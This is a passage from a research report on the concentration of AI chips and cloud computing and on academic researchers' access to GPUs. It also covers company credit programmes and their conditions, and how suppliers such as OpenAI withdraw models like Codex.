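Every model also needs hardware, where concentration is highest among chip makers. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), NVIDIA supplies about 60% of the world's AI computing power, and its competitors include AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. That share alone adds about 3,600 to the index. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, also describes NVIDIA as dominant in high-end data-centre chips for both training and running models.

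NVIDIA's position may be weakening. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November 2026 that AMD and other smaller rivals had begun to win customers even before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month.

The market for cloud services is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives estimates by the market-research company Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of business spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX had 3% after buying the AI company xAI, and many others had 2% or less. The index for these shares is about 1,350, roughly what it would be if seven or eight suppliers had equal shares.

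The three leaders' combined share has barely moved. It was 61% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 63% a year earlier and 61% in 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These figures cover not just GPUs but all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting. Still, the research group Epoch AI considers it almost certain, in *AI Chip Owners*, that the same three companies lead in renting out AI chips.

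Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Google held the most, mainly because of its own TPU chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the largest American owners.

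Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting each into an equivalent number of NVIDIA H100s, based on its maximum speed at one type of arithmetic. Actual performance depends on the task. The estimates rely on company statements, analysts and press reports, and do not cover every owner.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and the big chip owners also rent capacity to other customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. The 71% is a share of ownership, so it does not show that five companies' own AI projects use most of the world's computing power.

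Some companies supply both models and the computing power to run them. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out computing power and supplies both closed and open-weight models. Anthropic competes with Google in models but gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon. A researcher who switches from Gemini to Claude changes model suppliers, but the new model may still run on Google's machines.

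### What matters to a laboratory with its own machines

A laboratory that owns its hardware does not depend equally on all these companies. In the audit, for example, Dong and colleagues ran Gemma 4 on a cluster with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and used about 90 GPU-hours in total. The extraction required chips from NVIDIA and weights from Google, but no cloud service. However, the team also used a closed service, Anthropic's Claude Code, to help review its programs.

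NVIDIA matters most when a laboratory buys or replaces its machines. Hao and colleagues reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models, which include large language models, and found that the ten most common types of GPU all came from NVIDIA. At most a quarter of the papers named their GPUs. A survey of authors covered 312 papers, of which only 24 used hardware other than GPUs, such as Google's TPUs or ordinary processors.

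NVIDIA's share of the chips that universities buy is probably higher than three-fifths, because laboratories would normally rent some of its competitors' chips rather than buy them. Google, for example, keeps many of its TPUs for its own work and for cloud customers, although Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

Cloud companies matter to a laboratory that owns its machines when a project outgrows them. Many projects don't, since accepted papers in the review by Hao and colleagues reported using a median of four GPUs, which can fit in one server. The companies with the largest data centres affect the laboratory less directly, by competing for the same chips.

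Owning GPUs gives a laboratory no more control over a closed model, and the laboratory still depends on Google for the next version of Gemma and on Alibaba for the next version of Qwen.

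## How much computing power academic researchers have

Complaints about academic computing often combine two different problems, scarcity and unequal access. If every university laboratory had two GPUs, access would be equal, but nobody could pre-train a large model. If half the laboratories had eight GPUs and the other half had eight hundred, access would be very unequal, but all of them could fine-tune a small model.

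A count of GPUs also leaves out how fast they are and how long researchers can use them. An RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card common in universities, has less than a quarter of the rated speed of an A100, the data-centre GPU that NVIDIA sold before the H100. A GPU that a student can keep for a month is more useful than one available only for an afternoon.

### Fifteen people with most of the GPUs

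In July 2021, a working group of the ACL surveyed the NLP community about its computing resources. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports 312 responses: 38.5% from students, 34.3% from academic postdocs and group leaders, and 24.7% from industry researchers. Of these respondents, 229 estimated how many GPUs they could use. Group leaders gave the average number available to each of their researchers.

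Among those 229 people, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people (6.6%) had more than 100 each, and the most anyone had was 3,000. Together the fifteen had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey, an average of about 640 each, compared with an average of seven or eight for everyone else.

More than half of respondents (57.4%) said that a lack of computing power had stopped them from running an experiment important to one of their projects in the previous year, while 36.2% had not had this problem. About a third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce an earlier result, and 30.1% said that reviewers had asked them for experiments they lacked the resources to run.

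In the survey, researchers at large companies reported the most GPUs and students the fewest, but every group included a few people with far more than their colleagues. Lee and colleagues conclude that these few extreme cases explain most of the disparity, rather than the general industry advantage that many people expected. Researchers at small companies reported few GPUs but had the least trouble running their experiments, so the number of GPUs researchers have is a poor guide to whether they have enough.

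However, the survey could easily have missed a real gap. An initial test showed that the number of GPUs differed between job groups. Lee and colleagues then compared the five groups in pairs, and because this meant ten comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.005 for each. The comparison between large companies and academic group leaders gave a p-value of 0.083. With 229 people in five groups and a few enormous values, only a very large and consistent difference would have met the threshold. One comparison on a different question did meet it, showing that students more often lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results than researchers at large companies did.

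The 85.6% figure may also be too high. Someone who shared a cluster of 3,000 GPUs with hundreds of colleagues could have reported all 3,000. The survey did not ask what type of GPU people had or how long they could use it. Respondents were volunteers, and none were from Africa. Lee and colleagues call the disparities they found "more indicative than representative".

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that compute was not their main or only constraint. More of them named talent than compute as an important factor. The two surveys are compatible, since a group can lack the GPUs for one experiment and still find it harder to recruit good people.

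### Four GPUs for days at a time

In April 2024, a team at Brown University asked academics what types of GPU they could use and for how long (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *$100K or 100 Days*). Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, and about 60% of them were PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre GPUs.

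Most respondents depended on machines at their own institution, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs on university machines, and another said waits were much longer before deadlines. For 41%, the university cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limited each experiment to the GPUs in one server. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower.

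Access to computing power varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A respondent in Switzerland expected the country's universities to soon share 10,000 H100s.

The 2024 figures come from fifty volunteers, recruited partly through Twitter and word of mouth. They cannot represent academic AI research, and each of them accounts for two percentage points. Later papers rely heavily on their answers without confirming them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites the figures of four GPUs and 85% without a cloud budget. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) gives the same 66% for low satisfaction and 10% for the newest hardware, but describes the respondents as "scientists".

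### What four GPUs can train

A simple formula gives the approximate amount of computation needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

An A100 GPU can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In practice it performs fewer, partly because data takes time to move through memory and between GPUs. If four A100s each reach 40% of their maximum, together they perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

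Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or 1.8 × 10²¹, operations. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that takes 3.6 million seconds, or about 42 days. The table compares this with training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about as much computation as Meta used for Llama 3 8B.

| | 1 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
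|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Time on four A100s | 42 days | 46 years |
| GPU-hours | about 4,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Rental at $1.35 per GPU-hour | about $5,400 | about $2.2 million |

The larger model has eight times as many parameters and fifty times as much training text, so training it takes 400 times as much computation. A laboratory would need about 1,600 A100s to train it in 42 days.

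Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long pre-training would take on hardware that universities have by timing a few training steps on various sets of GPUs. One of their examples was Pythia-1B, a fully open model that matches the smaller model in the table. Its makers had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With ordinary settings, four A100s would take 41 days to train it, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

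They then tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, along with faster code for the model's main calculations. One technique divides the data needed for training among the GPUs so that none has to keep a full copy. The best combination reduced the estimate to 18 days.

The 18-day estimate is probably too optimistic. By Khandelwal and colleagues' own count, training Pythia-1B takes 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. Four A100s would need just under 18 days for that even if they ran at maximum speed throughout, which the researchers call unrealistic. A full run would also have overheads that a few timed steps might miss, so it would probably take between 18 and 41 days.

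Larger models soon become impractical to train. Even with the best settings, training a Pythia model on four A100s would take an estimated 71 days for 2.8 billion parameters and 170 days for 6.9 billion. Eight H100s would reduce these estimates to 15 and 32 days.

Research also usually needs more than one run. Suppose a team wants to know whether one mix of training text produces a better model than another. If it trains three models on each mix to check that the difference isn't due to chance, it needs six runs. At 42 days each, the six runs would occupy four A100s for more than eight months.

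### Fine-tuning, inference and prices in 2026

By the same formula, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 80 minutes on the same four A100s. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training, although GPUs often run less efficiently when generating text. The whole audit by Dong and colleagues took less than a day on four GPUs. Researchers with typical academic hardware can therefore fine-tune, run and study many open-weight models that they could not have pre-trained.

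Even fine-tuning can be difficult on shared machines. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) describes a competition to predict who would have a child, in which one team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on servers with four A100s each. The total allowance was about 4,800 GPU-hours, more than the 1-billion-parameter model in the table would need. But of the three teams that used the GPUs, one failed to produce a valid entry, mainly because of problems with the computing system.

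The rental costs in the table use a price from October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists A100s at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour and H100s at $2.73 from the rental company Massed Compute. Prices vary between suppliers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price for an H100 in the same month at $3.53.

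At these prices, many grants could pay for one run of the smaller model, but few could pay for the larger one. Storage, staff and failed attempts would add to the cost of either. In September 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with four A100s at $85,000. Renting four A100s at $1.35 an hour each would cost the same after a little under two years of continuous use.

Hardware has since become more expensive. CRCD, the University of Pittsburgh's research-computing centre, added 120 GPUs in its 2026 financial year, including 16 H200s. It reports that its new resources would cost more than twice as much to buy now, because supply problems have raised prices.

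### GPUs in published papers

Published papers provide larger samples than surveys, but they show how much computing power researchers used, not how much they had. A researcher with access to a thousand GPUs may need only four for a particular paper. A team that abandons a project because it has too few GPUs may not publish a paper about it at all.

Among the accepted papers on foundation models that Hao and colleagues reviewed, the median number of GPUs used per paper was four, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Papers about pre-training used significantly more GPUs than papers about fine-tuning or inference. The team found no strong relationship between the amount of compute and whether the senior author worked in academia or industry, although industry dominated at the highest computing speeds.

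Most papers did not report how many GPUs the research used. An automated search found a number in only 16.5% of them. The true share is probably higher, since human readers checked 312 papers and found a number in 172, while the search found one in only 116 of the same papers.

Even the published GPU counts are often too low. From September to December 2024, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about those 312 papers. For 140 papers, they could compare the author's answer with the published count. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated for 46% of these papers, and fewer for 15%. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

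In a newer study of NLP, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences of 2020 to 2025. For each paper, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest set reported by the GPUs' rated speed. They could do this fully for 5,360 papers, because the rest did not give both the type and number of GPUs.

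Median computing power rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the rated speed of four A100 GPUs. Most of the growth came from newer GPUs and from more papers using three to eight of them. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more.

Chen and colleagues also found that papers with company authors reported more powerful hardware than other papers did, after adjusting for year, conference and topic. This is better evidence on the gap between industry and academia than the 2021 survey, because it covers thousands of papers and takes the type of GPU into account. But many of these papers also had university authors, who may have used the company's machines, so the result does not show how much hardware academics can use without a company partner.

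### More GPUs and more citations

Papers that use more computing power tend to receive more citations. Hao and colleagues found that citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs used, but more strongly related to the GPUs' combined speed. They also found that papers rejected from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted papers, although the GPU counts of the two groups overlapped almost completely.

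Chen and colleagues measured the size of the citation advantage by ranking papers by citations against others on the same topic from the same year. They used only papers from 2020 to 2023 so that each had time to be cited. Ten times as much GPU capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. Adding GPU capability to their statistical model explained only 0.4% more of the variation in citation rank. Unlike Hao and colleagues, they found that citations were more consistently related to the number of GPUs than to newer hardware.

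Computing power was much more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported GPU capability, but only 27% to 32% of citations and 20% to 33% of awards.

Groups with more GPUs may also have better-known members and more money for staff and travel, so these associations do not show that GPUs themselves increase citations. The associations are small, which suggests that a laboratory with four GPUs can publish influential NLP research, but citation counts don't measure the experiments that the laboratory could not attempt.

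### Differences between institutions

The audit by Dong and colleagues shows how unevenly institutions use different kinds of model. It summarises the inequality with a Gini index, which is 0 if all institutions have the same amount and approaches 1 if one institution has everything:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is use at institution i, n is the number of institutions and x̄ is the average use. The formula adds up the differences in use between all pairs of institutions, counting each pair twice, and adjusts the total for n and x̄. Suppose four universities publish seven, one, one and one papers that use a certain model. The average is 2.5, the differences add up to 36, and the index is 36 ÷ 80, or 0.45.

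The index for closed models fell from 0.98 in 2021 to between 0.82 and 0.83 in 2026. By 2026, it had reached the same range for open-weight models with up to 10 billion parameters, but it was still 0.90 for those with more than 70 billion.

Models of BERT's generation have had an index of about 0.81 since 2018, even though most laboratories can run them, often on one GPU. The index is high mainly because a few large institutions publish many papers and thousands of others publish very few. For the numbers above, 0.81 is therefore a better baseline than zero. By that standard, access to closed and small open-weight models is now about as equal as access to BERT, while the largest open-weight models remain harder to use.

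In the audit, 12,198 papers used a 7-billion-parameter model and 4,605 used one with 70 billion. Memory helps to explain the difference. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model need about 16 gigabytes and fit on one RTX 3090. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need about 140 gigabytes, or at least two 80-gigabyte A100s, before counting the memory for the text it processes.

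The index also cannot show who supplied the hardware. When a paper has authors from several institutions, Dong and colleagues divide the credit among them, but one institution may have provided all the GPUs.

Records of computing facilities and their use also show large differences between types of university. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities run their own computing cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). In the United States, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the R1 universities, which do the most research, accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on national resources from 2014 to 2023. These shares mean that the average R1 user received only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere, so most of the imbalance came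 from R1 universities having more users.

Even leading American universities are falling behind national facilities and companies in computing power. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates that university clusters grow by about 18% a year, more slowly than national and industrial ones.

### Differences between countries

Dong and colleagues also compared the models used in each country with its income per person. In 2025, countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher had incomes about 32% higher on average. Countries where the share using BERT-era models was ten points higher had incomes about 26% lower on average.

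The link with income was weaker for closed models, at 14%, and could have been due to chance. Dong and colleagues consider this consistent with APIs requiring no local hardware. The 2024 figures fit that explanation less well, because the link was stronger for closed models (27%) than for open-weight models (20%).

National income is not the only influence. The table shows the percentage of papers from 2023 to 2026 that used each kind of model. One paper can use all three.

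| Country | Closed | Open-weight | BERT-era |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55.5% | 68.3% | 51.1% |
| United States | 56.4% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| Germany | 33.6% | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Finland | 30.4% | 23.2% | 46.4% |
| Vietnam | 42.6% | 45.9% | 69.3% |
| India | 32.2% | 38.7% | 68.0% |
| Bangladesh | 23.7% | 31.4% | 80.3% |
| Brazil | 29.0% | 23.4% | 50.5% |

Researchers in Finland use open-weight models about as rarely as those in Brazil, and researchers in Vietnam use them slightly more often than those in Germany. Research topics could explain part of this, since a small BERT-era model may be sensible for classifying text or analysing grammar. The high share of older models in Bangladesh and India is consistent with a shortage of GPUs but does not prove one. For South Asia and Latin America, such figures are an indirect substitute for surveying researchers about their hardware.

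The most widely repeated figure for Africa comes from the United Nations Development Programme. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites it for the claim that only 5% of the continent's AI talent has adequate computing resources. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* applies the 5% to Africa's "AI research community" and adds that the other 95% rely on limited free tools. It also states that African researchers wait six days for each round of an experiment, compared with 30 minutes in the G7 countries.

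The 5% figure is hard to compare with the other surveys. "AI talent" could include software developers and students who do no research, and what counts as adequate depends on whether someone wants to fine-tune a small model or pre-train a large one. A single waiting time also can't describe every experiment. An average for the whole continent hides large differences between countries. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt as making progress while most other countries remain on the margins.

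Researchers without GPUs can use an API instead, but they may pay more for it than researchers elsewhere. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for the same amount of useful output. Providers also set prices in US dollars, so an experiment can become more expensive partway through if the local currency falls.

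## Donated GPUs, cloud credits and API credits

Researchers who cannot pay for GPUs or API use can request free access from the companies that sell them. A gift of computing is hardware, machine time or credits that a company provides free and without commissioning particular research. Companies often call these gifts grants or awards.

### How a gift differs from other support

Someone who buys computing power chooses the supplier and the project, and only has to pay and follow the seller's terms of service. In a research contract, a company and a university agree on the work, and the company may get rights to the results or time to read a paper before it is published. A public grant comes from a government agency, which usually asks other researchers to judge the applications and requires reports on the results.

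The company chooses who receives a gift, using its own criteria. It may ask for something in return, such as an acknowledgement in the paper, feedback on its product or use of its software, and the more it asks for, the more the gift resembles a contract.

A laboratory can keep using a donated GPU for as long as it works, but unused credits expire after a fixed period. Time on a public supercomputer can expire too. Researchers also cannot spend one company's credits on a competitor's model.

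### What the companies offer

NVIDIA's March 2026 *Call for Proposals* for AI training and model development offers up to 30,000 hours on H100 GPUs. Renting 30,000 hours at Massed Compute's October 2026 price of $2.73 an hour would cost about $82,000. The maximum award is almost twice the GPU time the *It's All Training* project used to train its models from scratch, including exploratory work.

A recipient can run at most eight GPUs at once and loses any hours left after six months. Eight GPUs running day and night take 156 days to use 30,000 hours, so a team that leaves them idle for more than about 26 days, perhaps while it prepares its data, cannot use the whole award. NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* for inference, agents and systems software has the same limits but also offers up to two DGX Spark desktop computers, which NVIDIA ships to the recipient.

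Only full-time faculty at institutions that award PhDs can apply. Students and postdocs need a faculty member to submit a proposal for them. The PhD requirement probably excludes the liberal arts college professor in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, since few such colleges award PhDs.

It is unclear whether the programme was open in late 2026. In August, NVIDIA said on its *Academic Grant Program* page that it was not accepting new applications, but Vanderbilt University's page, *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program*, listed a deadline of 1 October. The programme works in quarterly rounds, so NVIDIA may have closed it temporarily, or the university's listing may have been out of date.

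Google's *TPU Research Cloud* provides free use of a cluster of more than 1,000 TPUs. Participants still pay for storage and for the ordinary cloud machines that control the TPUs, though Google says these costs are generally minimal. Google also gives away general cloud credits. In 2025, *Google Cloud Platform*, a guide from the University of British Columbia's research-computing group (UBC ARC), listed credits of up to $5,000 for faculty, postdocs and PhD students.

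OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits to spend on any of its public models within 12 months. It particularly encourages early-career researchers and people with little money to apply. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where the company offers its API. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for the credits.

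A thousand dollars would pay for GPT grading of more than sixty methods at the *LLM-as-a-Tutor* project's rate of about $15 per method. In 2026 OpenAI also started a programme that gives academics free use of ChatGPT. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes it as centred on model access, training and hands-on support for scientific work. An experiment that sends thousands of questions to a model would normally still need the API.

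Anthropic makes larger awards, mainly for other sciences. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, it offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme, along with 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions. The earlier limit was $20,000, to be spent within six months. The programme at first supported mostly biology, but the company now wants applications from other fields.

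Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program may suit NLP researchers better. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's description of it as free credits for work on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). The work must be on topics Anthropic considers "high priority". In September 2026, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to this programme.

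Anthropic's AI for Science rules, updated on 25 August 2026, bar legal residents of China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from receiving credits, whatever their project. This matters for NLP research in China, where Dong and colleagues found that more than half of papers from 2023 to 2026 used a closed model.

### What recipients must do

The table compares the published conditions of four programmes. Recipients of NVIDIA's and Google's awards also have to accept separate terms and conditions.

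| Programme | Limits on topics or tools | Duty to acknowledge the company | Company review before publication | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA academic grants | Listed themes; NVIDIA's models or software | Reasonable efforts | None in the calls | Tell NVIDIA about papers, talks, code and data |
| Google TPU Research Cloud | Must follow Google's AI Principles | None among the listed requirements | None among the listed requirements | Share the research publicly; give Google detailed feedback |
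| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Preferred areas, with others welcome | None in the programme description | None in the programme description | Follow the usage policies |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientific projects that pass a biosecurity check | None in the rules | None in the rules | Take part in surveys and interviews; let Anthropic use names and photographs in advertising |

The absence of a review clause is most informative for Anthropic, because the company describes its rules as the entire agreement about the programme. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes publications about its API, including work on weaknesses, safety problems and bias, and asks researchers to report security flaws to it immediately. If a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI may take "appropriate actions to protect our users", which the policy does not define. An older version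 of the policy, archived by ToS;DR, a project that collects terms of service, stated that researchers did not have to give OpenAI advance notice of a paper.

Anthropic kept a right of review when it gave outsiders access to data instead of credits. In spring 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied summaries of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the contracts let the company review the work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and information that could help people misuse Claude. The researchers could otherwise publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Accuracy is the broadest ground for review, because the company and the researchers can disagree about whether a critical finding is accurate.

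NVIDIA places the clearest limit on how researchers work. Projects that use AI models must include NVIDIA's own, such as Nemotron, "wherever possible", and other projects must make extensive use of its software. NVIDIA was not among the five leading developers of open-weight models in the audit by Dong and colleagues, so many applicants would have to add or switch to a model they would not otherwise have chosen. Adding Nemotron to a comparison of Llama and Qwen does little harm, but the requirement matters more in a study of one model's internal workings, where researchers may have chosen Llama because of earlier results on it.

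OpenAI favours certain topics, including fairness, robustness, misuse, effects on society and the internal workings of models. It invites proposals on other topics, but it also checks whether an application matches the programme's research priorities. A project on Finnish grammar, for example, could therefore be allowed and still have a poor chance.

A company's usage policy normally applies to researchers whether they receive free API credits or pay full price, so refusing the credits would not remove its restrictions. Research on how to trick a model into producing harmful text may break this policy. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if it suspends their accounts. Anthropic gives AI for Science recipients no exemption for such tests.

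Unreleased models come with tighter conditions. When OpenAI invited researchers to test o3-mini before release, its *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed only safety research. The company could read prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and could end their access.

### How much research depends on gifts

The best available figures on funding come from Hao and colleagues, who used GPT-4o mini to look for funders in 6,517 foundation-model papers published between 2022 and 2024. They found a type of funder in only 998 papers (15.3%). Of these, 85.5% named a government, 29.3% a company and 10.3% a foundation.

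These percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper can have several funders. About half of the papers with company support must also have had government support, or more if some papers named neither. Company funding therefore often supplements public money instead of replacing it.

The 29.3% figure cannot be applied to the whole field. It represents 291 papers, or 4.5% of all papers reviewed, and the true share could be much higher than 4.5% because most papers gave no usable information. The automated search missed many GPU counts and may have missed funders too. The papers that name a funder may also be unrepresentative. Government agencies commonly require an acknowledgement, which would make public money easier to find than a gift without that condition.

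Neither the study by Hao and colleagues nor the survey of careers by Abdalla and colleagues measures donated compute. The study puts all company support, whether money, hardware or credits, in one category, and the survey counts company funding from any point in a person's career.

Counting acknowledgements of donated compute would help, but the count would probably miss API credits more often than NVIDIA's donations. NVIDIA asks recipients to name the company and describe how its hardware and software contributed, while OpenAI's programme description and Anthropic's rules contain no such request. Acknowledgements also rarely show whether the research could have gone ahead without the gift, though the one in *Convergent Evolution* does.

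Gil and Jha report that participants in the US workshop on research computing thought researchers relied on the "goodwill" of industry for some key resources, particularly cloud computing, software services and open models. This is a judgement by people who know the field, not an estimate of how many projects would stop if companies gave less.

### Whether gifts make researchers cautious

Critics of company funding worry that recipients will hesitate to publish work that harms the donor. The programmes give some grounds for this worry, because most researchers need more computing power after an award runs out. NVIDIA allows each person one award a year, and recipients who don't report their publications may do worse in later rounds. OpenAI asks researchers who want more credits to submit a new application describing their progress. Both companies can therefore know what a researcher found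 with one award before deciding whether to grant another.

The companies also rarely explain a refusal. NVIDIA gives no individual feedback, and Anthropic does not reply individually to unsuccessful AI for Science applicants. If a researcher publishes a damaging study of a donor's model and the donor then rejects their next proposal, they cannot tell whether the study played any part. Colleagues who hear about it may become more careful about criticizing the donor, even if the proposal was rejected because it was weak.

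However, several companies invite unfavorable findings. NVIDIA asks for benchmarks that reveal the limitations and failures of Nemotron. OpenAI wants to know how people could misuse its API. Anthropic's *Wellbeing research grants* provide $5 million for studies of how AI affects its users, and the company promises that recipients will "work fully independently". A company can still be more open to criticism that helps it improve a product than to criticism that might drive away customers or lead governments to regulate it.

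The size of the gift probably matters too. Few established researchers would hide an important result to protect $1,000 in API credits, since publishing it could do more for their careers. A small laboratory might hesitate more if it risked losing NVIDIA's largest award, which is worth about as much as the machine with four A100s that Khandelwal and colleagues priced at $85,000.

Gifts can help the many researchers who have no budget for cloud computing, including most of those Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed. Even a small credit would let them run experiments they would otherwise have to drop. But gifts reduce inequality only if they reach people who lack resources, and Gil and Jha report that industry investment in AI resources tends to go to a handful of elite universities. OpenAI's stated preference for poorly funded researchers works against this pattern. NVIDIA's eligibility rule,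 however, excludes many smaller institutions. NVIDIA also lists inexperience with its technology among its reasons for declining proposals, which favours laboratories that already have its equipment.

The published terms cannot show whether recipients censor themselves, because recipients can do so without any term requiring it. Comparing funded and unfunded researchers would not settle the question, since companies may choose people who already agree with them. A company could make better evidence possible by drawing winners at random from equally good applications, so that others could compare what winners and losers went on to publish about it. Until someone runs such a test, the influence on researchers' tools is better established than the influence on their conclusions, because NVIDIA openly requires it.

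### When credits expire before the reviews arrive

Suppose a doctoral student receives $1,000 in OpenAI credits on 1 November 2025. The student spends the winter and spring writing a test of how well models follow instructions in Welsh. In July, running the test on two OpenAI models costs $700. The student submits the paper in September and keeps the remaining $300 for any further experiments the reviewers request.

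The reviews arrive on 15 November 2026, two weeks after the credits expired. One reviewer suspects that the results depend on how the student worded the instructions and asks for a second wording. Running it on part of the test would cost $200, and the student has a week to reply.

OpenAI does not extend or restore expired credits. The student can apply again, but the company will not review the application until December, and new credits would probably arrive in January or February. A test on an open-weight model could start the same day on the laboratory's own GPUs, but it would not show whether the OpenAI results depend on the wording.

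The model is still available after the subsidy expires, so the student can pay the $200. A supervisor with a grant could cover that in minutes, but a student without such a supervisor might have to leave the reviewer's question unanswered, even though the experiment is cheap and easy to run.

With planning, the student could have spent the last $300 in October on a second wording, which reviewers often request. If the student had also saved every answer from July, they could have applied a new scoring method without calling the API again. OpenAI does not transfer credits to a new institution, so the student could not have taken them to another university before they expired.

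Six-month awards leave less room for delay. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, projects took 161 days on average, with a median of 123. An average project that began on the first day of an NVIDIA award would finish with about three weeks left to use the GPU hours, and reviews would probably arrive after the hours had expired. If a reviewer then asked for experiments that needed a tenth of the original award, or 3,000 H100 hours, renting that time at Massed Compute's price would cost about $8,200.

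## How suppliers withdraw or restrict access

The student could make up for the expired credits with $200 only because OpenAI still ran the model and let the student use it. Supplier control is the power to retire, alter, price, ration or refuse what researchers use. Altering a model can change results without anyone noticing, and a refusal can prevent research on a topic or exclude a person.

Governments can also order companies to restrict access. When researchers complain, a company can reverse its own decision but not a legal order.

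### The end of Codex

Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to write code and had offered free since 2021 as a limited test product. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support three days later. In an email copied in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, the company listed four Codex models and told users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. This is only a rough measure of how many papers used the model, because it misses papers published elsewhere and may include some that mentioned Codex without running it. AI Snake Oil also argued that GPT-3.5 was no substitute, because it did worse than Codex in some settings and because nobody could tell whether a different result on a newer model came from the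 model or from an error in the original paper.

OpenAI soon partly reversed the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Twitter to keep supporting the model for researchers, writing, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model." Researchers had to apply through a form, but OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher or how many people it would approve. It offered access only "for a limited period of time".

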